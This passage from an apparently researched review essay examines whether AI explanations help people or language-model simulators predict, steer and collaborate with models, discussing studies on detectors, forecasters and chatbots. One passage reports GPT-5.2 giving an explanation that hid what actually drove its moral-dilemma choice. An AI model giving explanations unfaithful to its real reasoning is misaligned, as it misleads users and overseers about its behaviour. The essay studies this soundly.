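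The tie in prediction may be due more to the test than to the explanations. Participants knew the true fat content, and the AI was right about three-quarters of the plates. Anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have predicted 75 per cent of the AI's decisions, 11 percentage points more than the average participant. Where the explanation was faulty, people did worse than guessing, probably because many gave the true answer. Colin and colleagues later designed their image tasks to prevent this shortcut.

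### Attention and thinking aloud

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort. Predicting the AI's answer directs people's attention to the explanation, whereas someone deciding about a meal can accept the answer without reading further. People who predicted the AI found the ingredient lists more demanding, while those who made decisions could avoid that effort and may have taken a detailed list as a sign that the AI was competent.

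A smaller study gives this idea some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Buçinca and colleagues expected them to prefer the same explanations as the online participants who had done the same task. Instead, eight preferred the examples and ten found them easier to understand, much like the people who had predicted the AI. Thinking aloud may have made them analyse explanations that they would otherwise have skimmed. If so, this standard method for studying how people think about an AI also changes how they use it. But these participants differed from the online ones in other ways, and no comparison group did the task in silence.

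In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had the same people predict a model's estimates and then use the model. Their first experiment had about 1,000 participants and a model that estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, and only some participants saw its formula. Every version gave the same estimates.

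People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's estimates best, but when following those estimates would have helped, they followed them no more closely than others did. The model's estimates were far too high for two unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and people who could see a formula corrected them less than people who could not. In a later experiment, this difference almost disappeared when people got a note about the odd layout. The formula seems to have distracted people from the apartment itself, so they could understand the model better and still be worse at catching its mistakes.

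### Editing reviews to lower a detector's confidence

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) combined prediction with steering. Participants worked with detectors that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Unaided people classify about 60 per cent of these reviews correctly and the detectors nearly 90 per cent, so participants could not assume that a detector would agree with them.

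One detector was a linear model, which gives every word a fixed weight, or coefficient, and adds the weights up. The other used BERT, an early neural language model whose calculations people cannot read this way. For each of 30 reviews, participants guessed the detector's verdict and then had up to three minutes to edit the text to lower the detector's confidence in that verdict. They had to keep the guest's experience the same, so they could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent rude staff.

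The detector's confidence updated on screen as participants edited each review. Most groups also saw important words highlighted in the 20 practice reviews. The ten test reviews still showed the confidence figure but had no highlighting.

For BERT, some groups saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients, another feature attribution method. Both methods explain one review at a time. Arora and colleagues also trained a linear model to imitate BERT's verdicts on 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it matched 88.2 per cent of them. One group saw highlights based on the linear model's coefficients. Another saw those highlights and a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict.

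| Detector and explanation | Verdicts predicted correctly | Average fall in confidence, test reviews (points) | Verdicts reversed, test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear, coefficients | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, imitation's coefficients | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
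| BERT, imitation's coefficients and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved prediction, but the explanations differed in how much they helped people edit reviews to change BERT's classification. With the imitation's coefficients and word list, people reversed the classification of nearly a third of the test reviews, compared with an eighth for people who had seen no explanation. The coefficients alone produced a smaller and less certain gain, and neither LIME nor integrated gradients produced a significant one.

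The evidence for the linear model's own coefficients is weaker than Arora and colleagues suggest. They call the three-point gain in lowering the model's confidence statistically significant, but their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, which includes zero.

Those coefficients helped a great deal while people could see them. On the practice reviews, people with highlighted coefficients reversed 36.7 per cent of the linear model's predictions, compared with 8.2 per cent for people without them. Once the highlights disappeared, the two groups performed almost equally. If Arora and colleagues had tested people only with the explanation on screen, they would have measured how useful it was as a tool but found out little about what people had learned from it. People who had seen the word list kept much more of their advantage, perhaps because a short list that applies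 to every review is easier to remember.

### Partial knowledge and trial and error

The linear model shows why people might be able to steer a detector that they cannot predict. Its score for a review is

S = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where each w is the contribution of one word. Suppose that a score above zero means "fake", and that somebody has learned only that "my" contributes 0.3 and "family" 0.2. To predict the verdict, they need to know whether the whole sum is above zero, which depends on perhaps a hundred other words. To lower the score by 0.5, they only have to remove those two words, whatever the others contribute. BERT does not simply add up words, but the imitation's high rate of agreement suggests that similar edits will often work.

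Editing can therefore reveal partial knowledge that a prediction score does not reveal. Speith and colleagues rank intervening as more demanding than predicting, but which is harder depends on the goal. The sugar factory's managers had to reach a particular output, whereas any fall in confidence counted as progress in the editing task.

Participants could also use the live confidence figure for trial and error. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, and even those who had seen no explanation reversed some verdicts. Every group had this figure, so it alone cannot explain why some groups did better than others. But it makes an individual's score hard to interpret, because a patient person could succeed by trying one word after another. To test people's knowledge without the search, researchers could ask them to predict which of two edits would lower the confidence more.

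People could also have followed the word list like a recipe. About one edit in five used a word from it, and people could insert or delete these words without knowing how BERT combined them. They had learned something true about BERT's behaviour, but the task didn't require them to know more.

LIME failed even though people used its highlights. Among those who saw them, 67 per cent of first word substitutions fell on the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words. But editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by the other methods. So a poor editing score may mean that the explanation was poor, rather than that the person failed to learn from it.

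The prediction results also don't rule out a modest benefit. The estimated gain from the imitation's coefficients was 3.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.0 to 8.8.

### The accuracy of people and AI together

Employers who give staff an AI adviser usually care most about joint performance, meaning how good the final decisions are. This is a further step away from understanding. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the person is right in a share k of those cases, and the person is also right in a share c of the cases where the AI is wrong, then

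joint accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × c

Somebody who accepts every answer has k = 1 and c = 0, so they match the AI's accuracy without needing to understand it. In the meal experiment, that strategy would have scored 75 per cent. People who saw the examples had k = 0.78 and c = 0.63, which gives a score of about 74 per cent. They corrected nearly two-thirds of the AI's mistakes, but they also rejected 22 per cent of its right answers, and right answers were three times as common as mistakes.

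When an AI is much better than a person at a task, any explanation that persuades people to agree with the AI will raise joint accuracy, whether or not they understand the AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem throughout the earlier literature. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1 per cent alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI's help, but the AI scored 87.0 per cent alone.

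Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw explanations. The explanations were highlighted phrases for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

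In all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, unaided people scored 82 per cent and the AI 84 per cent, while people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89 per cent. People who also saw highlighted words as an explanation scored 88 per cent, and no form of explanation significantly improved on showing only the answer and confidence in any task. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. But on beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI but didn't help them tell its good answers from its bad ones.

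A person can also understand an AI but have little useful information to add to its answers. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews. They calculated how well an ideal decision-maker, who knew when to trust the AI, could score by choosing between its answer and a person's own. This score was only marginally higher than that from always following the AI, because people's own judgements contained so little extra information.

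Bansal's logic questions left much more room for improvement. Guo and colleagues found that following the AI slightly too often reduced participants' performance only a little, while following it on the wrong questions reduced it far more. A better mental model ought to help people judge which questions to follow the AI on, so joint accuracy is more informative about understanding when there is such room for improvement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, recommend estimating this room before running an experiment, so that researchers can tell a useless explanation from a task in which no explanation could have helped much.

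In more recent studies, people and AI working together still often do worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI help outperformed unaided people by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI. The same researchers' earlier review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered mostly older systems and found a shortfall of 0.23.

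People may need to find out when the AI was wrong before they can make good use of its explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies behind the earlier review. When people saw explanations but got no feedback on the right answers, they and the AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both, the pair tended to do better than either alone, by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations, although the interval around that estimate included zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Bansal's participants received feedback after every answer and outperformed the AI, but those who saw no explanations did just as well as those who did.

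### Three separate scores for bicycle demand

Joint accuracy is easier to interpret when the same people also answer questions about the model. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to forecast how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. Everyone could see a model's forecast and graphs of how temperature, wind, time of day and other features contributed to it. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made some implausible forecasts, such as higher demand in strong winds.

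During 16 practice forecasts with feedback, participants could get help reading the graphs, either from a chatbot or from a fixed set of questions and answers. They then made new forecasts without this help or feedback. The researchers compared these forecasts with the true number of rentals, so this part of the study measured joint performance, not forward simulation. Afterward, participants answered two sets of eight multiple-choice questions, one on how the model used each feature and one on where it made large errors.

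| Measure | Baseline | Chatbot | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecasting error (rentals) | 120.6 (model alone) | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 20% (guessing) | 50% | 47% |
| Questions about its errors answered correctly | 17% (guessing) | 34% | 31% |

On average, participants made better forecasts than the model and did better than guessing on both sets of questions, and none of the three measures differed significantly between the two kinds of help. But Kruschel and colleagues do not report whether the people who understood the model best also made the best forecasts. Without that comparison, the consistency of the averages is no reason to use one score in place of another for an individual.

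People's knowledge of the model was also modest. Assuming they guessed at random when they didn't know an answer, they knew about 35 per cent of the answers about how the model worked and 20 per cent of those about its errors. Yet their forecasting errors were 18 per cent smaller than the model's. Common sense could account for much of this improvement, since people can doubt that strong winds encourage cycling without understanding the model. Even a rough guess can improve a forecast if the person chooses a figure between the guess and the model's forecast, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

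Kruschel and colleagues caution against treating accurate forecasts as direct evidence that people understood the model. For their planned full study, they want questions that better separate the model's logic from ordinary intuition about bicycle hire. They also intend to vary whether people see the graphs, which would show how much the explanations contribute to the forecasts. A larger sample would also help. With 42 people, the results are compatible with the chatbot having reduced the average forecasting error by about 10 rentals or increased it by about 15, compared with the fixed answers. A correlation between understanding and accuracy would have to reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant at that sample size.

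## People predicting a chatbot's next answer

The detectors, classifiers and forecasting models in the last two sections each produced a label or a number, so it was clear whether a prediction about them was right. A chatbot can word the same answer in many ways, which makes predictions harder to score. It can also explain its answers in fluent prose, which may persuade people without helping them predict its next answer.

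Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, proposed testing a model's explanations of its answers by their counterfactual simulatability, which is how well people who have read an answer and its explanation can predict the model's answer to a related question. For example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to get in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find. The explanation was factually correct but gave readers a wrong mental model of GPT-4.

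Chen and colleagues give each explanation two scores. Precision is how often people correctly predict the model's answers to follow-up questions, counting only questions whose answers they think they can infer from the explanation. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation scores higher if it applies to a wider range of questions. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84 per cent. Precision was almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation (a correlation of 0.01), although raters agreed moderately well about plausibility (0.39).

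### Facts missing from the explanation

In one example that Chen and colleagues wrote to illustrate a good follow-up question, a model is asked whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. The model answers no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram. The follow-up asks whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. People are expected to predict that the model will say yes, since a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

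The explanation gives the weight of the pea but not of the dollar bill. Someone who follows the reasoning perfectly but thinks a bill weighs half a gram will predict the wrong answer. And if the model has the bill's weight wrong, it may answer no while reasoning the same way. A failed prediction can therefore mean that the person misread the explanation, that the model's answer did not follow from it, or that the person and the model differ on a fact.

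Chen and colleagues recognised this problem. They told people to accept the model's claims, however absurd, and to fill any gaps with their own knowledge. If a model answers that omnivores can use chopsticks, people should predict that it will answer that pigs can too, because pigs are omnivores. Asking the model whether pigs are omnivores would be more accurate, but Chen and colleagues thought this would take too long for every follow-up. They suggest that in a longer conversation, users could ask the model these questions themselves.

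People can also use general knowledge to predict a chatbot's answers, as they can with image classifiers. The models in the study answered 76 per cent of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so someone who knew all the right answers would have predicted the models' answers at least 76 per cent of the time. The average precision in the experiment was only slightly higher, at 80 per cent. The two figures come from different questions, and few people know all the answers, but without a control group the experiment could not show how much the explanations helped.

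### Scoring open-ended answers

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary or a piece of medical advice. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore split each explanation into small units and checked how many appeared in the model's answer to a new input. For example, if a model explains that its summaries include the key event, its summary of an article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics should mention the ceremony.

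With GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries, depending on the type of explanation, but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that the test may work better for tasks that depend on skill than for tasks that depend on knowledge. A model can summarise any article in the same way, but its medical advice may change with a single symptom.

However, the annotators compared the explanation with an answer they could already see, rather than predicting the answer. The score therefore measures whether the model did what it had described, and we can only assume that a reader would have expected the same thing from the explanation. A high score may also reflect how obvious the explanation was, since most people would expect a summary to include the key event without being told.

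### Predicting GPT-4 with and without its explanations

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison. They used 50 StrategyQA questions, each with seven follow-ups. Language models wrote three of the follow-ups, and the other four changed the original question in a specific way. The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently.

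In the first phase, participants saw a question, a yes or no answer from a "robot" (GPT-4), and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their guess. They had to choose yes or no even if they had no idea. In the second phase, they repeated the task with the same material, but could also read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

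| Kind of follow-up | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| A condition reversed | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| A key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| A word of degree changed, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% | +2 |
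| Overall, as published | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

With the explanations, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale where 4 meant "confident" and 5 "very confident". Accuracy rose much less, and they still got over a third of their predictions wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports that many people in the curve experiment also believed they understood an AI they could not predict.

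Hong and Roth's human results don't support a conclusion as strong as theirs, that explanations improve people's ability to anticipate the model. Each row of the table covers 100 questions, so the overall gain is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. They give no significance test for this gain. People answered the same questions twice, so whether the gain is significant depends on how many predictions they changed. Even if all the predictions were independent, a net gain of 15 would be statistically significant only if people had changed fewer than about 60 of the 700.

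The order of the phases is also a problem. Everyone saw the explanations second, after practising the task and already thinking about the same questions. Thinking about the questions again could have produced the small gain in accuracy even without explanations, and familiarity could have produced some of the extra confidence. Hong and Roth could have separated these effects from the effect of the explanations by having half the participants repeat the questions without them.

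The rise in confidence would be less worrying if it had occurred mainly on correct predictions, because people would then have become better at knowing when they could predict GPT-4. Hong and Roth report only averages, so we can't tell whether this happened. Some participants' comments suggest that explanations could mislead them. One person read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's next answer, and say that such details may lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

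The results also concern an old model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Participants who often used chatbots may have based their expectations on newer models. A current model would probably make fewer factual mistakes on questions like these. People could then predict more of its answers from general knowledge, so an explanation would improve their predictions less.

### How the choice of follow-ups affects the score

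Without any explanation, accuracy ranged from 36 to 82 per cent depending on the kind of follow-up. That 46-point difference is more than 20 times the gain from the explanations. Hong and Roth's participants would have seemed to understand GPT-4 well if the study had used only changes of degree, but they would have done worse than random guessing if it had used only reversed conditions.

Much of this variation arises because repeating the model's first answer works better for some kinds of follow-up than for others. Hong and Roth's guidelines mentioned that the model might give the same answer if a follow-up closely resembled the original question. In their full set of questions, repeating the first answer would have been right for 60 to 65 per cent of follow-ups with added facts, a replaced term or a changed word of degree, but for only 47 to 50 per cent of the others. People did best on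 those three kinds, and they could have followed this rule without knowing how the model reasons.

Easy follow-ups also leave little room for improvement. If people already predict 82 per cent of answers correctly without an explanation, an explanation can add at most 18 percentage points. Some researchers therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible to get a normalised simulatability gain. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that when language models make the predictions, explanations help most clearly on questions where the models' accuracy without explanations is low.

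Hong and Roth's human results do not follow this pattern. The four kinds of follow-up with the most room for improvement gained less than a point on average, while the other three gained four points. Even when there is room to improve, an explanation is little help if it is not relevant to the follow-up. In one item, GPT-4 said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley because they have the wrong shape and weight, are not meant as targets and would be damaged. In the follow-up, somebody had altered the Oscars to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This removes the objection about shape and weight but leaves the others, and the explanation does not indicate which mattered most.

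The same consideration helps to explain why Chen and colleagues' figures are so much higher. On follow-ups written by language models, Hong and Roth's participants correctly predicted only 53 per cent of GPT-4's answers when shown an explanation, compared with about 82 per cent in the earlier study. But Chen and colleagues' readers could set aside any follow-up that the explanation did not settle, and they set aside about 41 per cent. If they had guessed at random on those, their accuracy would have been about 69 per cent. Chen and colleagues also showed the explanation to the language model that wrote the follow-ups. Hong and Roth gave the model that wrote theirs only the original question and a yes or no, so it could not write follow-ups that depended on the explanation.

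Both approaches can be useful. Leaving out questions that an explanation doesn't settle measures whether the explanation misleads people when they rely on it, while making people guess on every question measures how well they can predict the model on whatever comes up. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on which follow-up questions a language model writes, and recommend that users and developers decide which questions matter to them. A pharmacist, for example, might choose questions that customers ask about drug interactions.

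### Forecasting a chatbot's personality

People who set up their own chatbot need to predict its general manner more than its answer to any one question. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before talking to it, the participants predicted where it would fall on eight scales from 0 to 10, such as one from sycophantic to honest.

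Karny and colleagues compared these forecasts with scores based on the internal activity of the model, Llama-3.2-3B. For each trait, they had found the average difference between the model's internal activity when it displayed the trait and when it displayed the opposite. A chatbot's score measured how far its instructions moved the model's activity in that direction. They counted the two ends of each scale as separate traits, for a total of 16, one of which, toxicity, never appeared.

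For all 15 remaining traits, people who forecast more of a trait tended to have chatbots that scored higher on it. The correlation for empathy was 0.68. But the average forecast was significantly wrong for 11 of the 15. People expected their chatbots to be less sycophantic and more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual than the scores indicated.

These findings are compatible because a constant error doesn't affect a correlation. Suppose four chatbots score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for honesty and their makers forecast 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The correlation is perfect, although every forecast is 0.4 too high. These forecasts would help someone choose the most honest of the four but not decide whether any is honest enough for a vulnerable user. That decision requires calibrated forecasts, which match the true values on average, so researchers need to report calibration and correlation separately.

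In this study, the correlations are more trustworthy than the errors. Participants chose a number from 0 to 10 for each trait, but they could not have known that a score of 1 meant as much of the trait as the researchers' most extreme instructions had produced. Some of the apparent optimism may therefore come from converting between the scales. Optimism also cannot explain all the errors, because the largest was on seriousness, a neutral trait that people greatly underestimated in their chatbots. The scores also describe the model's internal activity after it read the instructions. Karny and colleagues checked them against the level of each trait that other instructions had called for, but did not check whether participants' chatbots behaved in conversation as the scores indicated.

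About half the participants then saw their chatbot's scores in a colourful chart. Afterwards they trusted the chatbot slightly more than the others (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The difference in trust is weak evidence, because it was the only significant result among ten comparisons and the change in trust did not differ between the two groups. Nobody made a second forecast after seeing the chart, so the study cannot show whether the chart improved anyone's mental model.

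### Generalising from a few answers

Most users never read a formal explanation of a chatbot. They infer what else it can do from how well it answers some questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 of these inferences. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.

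For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the chatbot's answer to one did not change people's estimate of whether it would get the other right. When people did revise their estimate, they seemed to reason much as they would about a person. They expected a model that could track which position each player held in a football match to solve a nearly identical puzzle, but Llama-2 70B solved only one of the two. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly but got basic arithmetic wrong. Wrong answers affected people's estimates more often than right ones.

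Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on these revisions and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight larger models. If b is the estimated belief that a model will answer correctly, and y is 1 when it does and 0 when it does not, each prediction earns

y · b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where a larger α puts more weight on doubting the model when it is wrong. The totals are scaled to run from 0 to 1. With α = 1, GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight, 0.569, and the weakest model scored 0.466. With α = 99, which suits someone who would use a model only if at least 99 per cent sure of its answer, GPT-4 had the lowest score. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people become overconfident in them.

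The evidence for that reversal is weak. At α = 99 the eight scores all lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and each came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's lead at α = 1 may not reflect good predictions either. If people gave every answer a 60 per cent chance of being right, a model right 80 per cent of the time would score 0.56 and one right 35 per cent of the time would score 0.47. Those two scores span almost the whole range that Vafa and colleagues found, and people could produce them without being able to tell which questions a model can answer.

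The scores at α = 99 suggest that people gave all eight models about a 60 per cent chance of being right on questions that the models got wrong. One remedy is to teach people where a model tends to fail, for example on linear equations with one variable. An earlier attempt at this did not make people more accurate when they answered questions with a language model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, point out that someone may rightly distrust the model on a question but be unable to answer it alone. When they scored people on whether they could anticipate the model's failures, teaching had a positive effect that had not appeared in the accuracy of assisted answers.

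Such lessons go out of date, however. Stringham and colleagues searched a set of school mathematics problems for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. They found five such skills for GPT-3.5, which accounted for 38 per cent of its errors, but only one for the newer GPT-4o, which accounted for 11 per cent. As models improve, their remaining errors may be harder to summarise in a rule that people can remember.

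### Following a model's reasoning

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested how well people can follow the long chains of reasoning that newer models write before they answer. They used two models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. They deleted one sentence at a time from the models' reasoning about simple arithmetic problems and recorded whether a later sentence changed. Eighty people with university degrees saw four earlier sentences and chose the one whose deletion had changed the later one. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

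In one example, a model working out how far a runner sprints each week wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. Deleting an earlier sentence that stated the same distance made no difference, presumably because the problem also gave the figure. A remark about breaking the problem down step by step was the sentence that mattered, because without it the model began to plan what to work out first.

This test is demanding because a deletion counts even if it only changes the order of statements in the model's answer, so someone could know how the model solves such problems and still fail. By contrast, participants could have predicted the final answers by doing the arithmetic themselves, because both models solved every problem.

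## Language models standing in for the human predictor

Hong and Roth's experiment with volunteers was too small to show whether GPT-4's explanations helped people predict its answers. Language models can make far more predictions at far lower cost, so many researchers now use them in place of people. A language model in this role is often called a simulator. Its score is a proxy for a person's score, which is itself a proxy for how well that person understands the model being explained.

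### Explanations from 18 models

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used five simulators to test whether the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers were faithful to how the models had reached those answers. Nobody can check this directly, so they relied on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs.

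In a typical item, a model reads a short profile of a patient, judges whether he has heart disease and explains why. A simulator sees the profile, the judgement and a second profile, and predicts the model's judgement of the second patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.

The second profile came from the same dataset and differed from the first in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Artificial changes can produce profiles that make no medical sense. Questions too far from the original can also depend on facts that the explanation leaves out, like the weight of a dollar bill in Chen and colleagues' example. Mayne and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, which covered three medical conditions, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

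Mayne and colleagues report the normalised simulatability gain, which is the gain divided by the largest gain possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the normalised gain is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33, which means they reduced errors by a third. A value of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they made no difference, and a negative value means they lowered accuracy. The measure becomes unstable when accuracy is already high. A rise from 0.95 to 0.96 gives a normalised gain of 0.20, although it is only one more correct prediction in a hundred.

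These are the results for five of the 18 models, averaged over the simulators:

| Model giving the explanations | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | Explanations after which all five simulators were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
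| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent. Very small models gave the least helpful explanations, but among the proprietary models, larger ones did not consistently do better.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five simulators. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again, and would not have suspected that the sex of the pedestrians mattered.

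Gains also varied widely by topic. The normalised gain was 43 per cent on diabetes but only 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from one Gemma model made predictions considerably worse (−30 per cent). Some errors were unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. But a simulator that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 78 per cent, compared with the 36 per cent measured, so randomness accounts for only a minority of the remaining errors for that model.

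### Explanations written by other models

A sensible paragraph about heart disease might help a simulator no matter who wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that other models lack.

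That advantage is small compared with the total gain. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9 per cent with a model's own explanations and 31.7 per cent with outsiders' explanations, or 88 per cent as much. In the other families, outsiders' explanations provided 91 to 95 per cent of the gain. Models trained on similar data may weigh risk factors in similar ways, so an outsider's explanation could be right about a model without any special knowledge of it. If so, most of the gain is evidence that the explanation describes how models of this kind tend to decide, rather than that a model has reported on itself.

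Part of the gain also came from correcting the simulators' tendency to predict changes that did not occur. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent. People may not share this tendency. If they already expect a model to give similar patients the same answer, explanations have fewer errors to correct.

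Explanations also helped some simulators more than others. Accuracy rose from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent for Qwen 3 32B, but only from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent for the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. The normalised gains, which divide each increase by the room for improvement, were 34 and 23 per cent, so they also depend on the simulator.

The experiment shows that the explanations contain information about the models' behaviour that some readers can use, but all five predictors were language models, so it doesn't show how much people would gain. A human reader might skim the explanation, misunderstand it or give too much weight to a vivid detail. The two-point gain among Hong and Roth's volunteers is a normalised gain of about 5 per cent. That is less than half the smallest gain in Mayne and colleagues' results, although the two studies used different models and questions.

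### Simulators that solve the task themselves

A simulator can also score well without using the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues examined this problem in September 2026 by repeating and extending ConSim, a test that Poché and others published in 2025. In ConSim, a simulator predicts the output of a text classifier, such as one that sorts short biographies by profession. It first reads a description of the task. Depending on the condition, it may also see 20 biographies with the classifier's answers, and explanations of how the classifier works. It then predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new biographies, without explanations for them.

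As Colin and colleagues did with their animal photographs, the researchers chose biographies so that the classifier was right about only half of them. A simulator that always names the true profession should therefore score 0.5. Yet on several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 after seeing only the task description and the class names.

To score 0.7, a simulator has to reproduce many of the classifier's mistakes. If it agrees with the classifier on a share a of the cases that the classifier gets right, and on a share b of those it gets wrong, its score is

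a/2 + b/2

Even if the simulator matches every right answer (a = 1), those answers contribute only 0.5. The wrong answers must contribute the other 0.2, so b must be at least 0.4. If the simulator matches only 90 per cent of the right answers, it must match half of the wrong ones.

The simulator had no information about this particular classifier, so the same texts probably misled both. For example, a surgeon's biography that mostly describes her clinic and patients could lead both to answer "physician". The simulator would then get credit for predicting the classifier when it had only made the same mistake.

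Adding explanations changed little. Poché and colleagues used four simulators to test word scores from LIME, written rationales and concept explanations, which list typical words for each pattern a classifier has learned. Concept explanations generally raised three simulators' scores by only one to three points, and the other two types helped less or not at all. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, scored lower with every type of explanation. When the researchers compared predictions made under different conditions, including the one with only the class names, 77 to 90 per cent were identical.

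On film reviews, simulators that had seen no examples gave the review's true sentiment more than 90 per cent of the time. In every condition, the simulators agreed with the classifier only 45 to 53 per cent of the time, about what one would expect if they were judging the reviews themselves rather than predicting its output. People sometimes do the same, and in the meal experiment many participants seem to have given the true answer when they were supposed to predict the AI's.

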